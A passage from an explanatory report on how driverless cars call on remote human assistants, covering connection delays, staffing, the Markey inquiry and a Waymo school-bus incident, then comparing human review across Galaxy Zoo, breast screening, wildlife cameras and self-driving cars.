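Driverless cars also rely on human help in some situations. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a person in a remote control centre, and the car has to keep operating safely until the person responds. Companies call this remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck encountering an unusual road closure. The remote worker gives information or advice, while the truck's software controls the steering and brakes.

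Other companies give people somewhat different roles. May Mobility's remote workers can suggest a choice or approve one the vehicle proposes. Tesla's can drive the vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo told a US senator that it does not drive its cars remotely, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said this had happened only in training.

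Outsiders do not know how often the cars request help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure. All seven refused to give it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility argued that companies measure these requests differently, so comparisons could be misleading.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) does report that about 70 people are on duty worldwide at any time. If every request took one minute and the staff did nothing else, they could handle at most 4,200 an hour. The real number could be far lower, so this upper limit is a poor substitute for the missing figure.

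The companies were more willing to report how fast their connections are. The table shows how long information takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote worker.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst delay reported |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
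| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |

(Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure.)

These delays do not include the time a person needs to notice the request, understand the scene and answer. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres a second. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, it would travel nearly 7 metres while the information went back and forth. If the person took another five seconds to respond, it would travel a further 67 metres. The senator had asked how long a person took to begin helping, and that figure would have been more useful than the network delay alone.

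A car therefore needs a safe action that does not depend on the answer. Interiano writes that if nobody responds, an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Several companies told the senator that their vehicles do something similar if the connection fails or becomes too slow.

Galaxy Zoo can leave a galaxy unlabelled until volunteers have time, but a self-driving car must either stop or keep moving while it waits for a person to respond. Stopping may be safe at the side of a quiet road but dangerous in a fast lane. The car therefore has to detect that a classification is uncertain early enough to reach a safe place, and the decision to ask a person has to take the danger of waiting into account.

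Requests can also arrive together. If a power cut switched off traffic lights across a city, many cars might need help within the same few minutes. A company staffed for an ordinary day could then have a long queue. Cars that could pull over safely would cause delays, but cars waiting in traffic could block emergency vehicles.

People's answers can also be wrong. According to the senator's office, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was extended and students were boarding. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said its system could reject a suggestion.

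This check may be weakest when it is most needed. If a car requests help because its software cannot determine whether a bus is stopping traffic, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about the bus. It can still avoid obstacles that its sensors detect, but that would not necessarily prevent it from breaking a traffic law that depends on the bus's sign.

The senator's office also questions the workers' qualifications, since about half of Waymo's remote workforce is abroad and needs only a local driving licence. It does not establish that this caused the incident. Outsiders cannot tell from one mistake how common wrong answers are, and they cannot calculate a rate because the companies have not disclosed the number of requests.

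Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the important question is whether the car and remote assistant are safe enough together. Fleet-wide crash rates include the effect of remote help, but they do not show whether the car or the person made each mistake. A regulator would need both the crash rates and the source of the mistakes to decide whether better software, better training or more staff would prevent the next accident. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey wants the federal government to oversee remote assistance.

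### The four uses compared

| | Galaxy Zoo | Breast screening | Wildlife cameras | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | An error in a catalogue or a missed rare object | Delayed treatment or unnecessary tests | A biased count or a missed rare animal | A crash, a traffic offence or a blocked road |
| Time for human review | Weeks or longer | Days or weeks | Usually days or longer | Seconds, unless the car can stop safely |
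| People who review a doubtful case | Often five to 40 volunteers | One or two radiologists, sometimes followed by a meeting | One or several volunteers or ecologists | Usually one remote worker |
| Whether the truth becomes known | Sometimes, from a better image | Often after a recall, but missed cancers may take years to appear | Sometimes, from other photographs | The outcome is often clear, but not what another action would have caused |

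When volunteers disagree, Galaxy Zoo can publish the fraction who chose each answer. A breast screening programme has to decide whether to recall a woman for further tests, even if two radiologists disagree. Some programmes hold a meeting to decide such cases. A self-driving car has to respond too quickly for people to discuss what to do.

The differences also affect how well people can check the machine. Galaxy Zoo could learn a lot by showing volunteers 300 random galaxies that Zoobot had classified alone. In MASAI, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7. A random check of 300 such scans would have about a 6% chance of including one of those cancers. To be fairly sure that the rate of detectable cancers was below 0.2 per 1,000, a programme would need to check about 15,000 scans and find none. A programme therefore also needs to follow the women's medical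 records to look for interval cancers.

Later medical records can reveal cancers that screening missed, but a wildlife project may have no later evidence about an animal that briefly passed a camera. Experts can inspect the photograph again, but if it is too dark or blurred, they may never know what it showed. Galaxy Zoo is in a better position because astronomers can observe the same galaxy again with a better telescope.

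Self-driving companies can record every request for help and review what happened. Aurora says it records these sessions and investigates any that are active during a crash. But when a car's software makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no request, so there is no session to review. To find those mistakes, a company also has to examine ordinary driving, including near misses and traffic offences that did not cause a crash.
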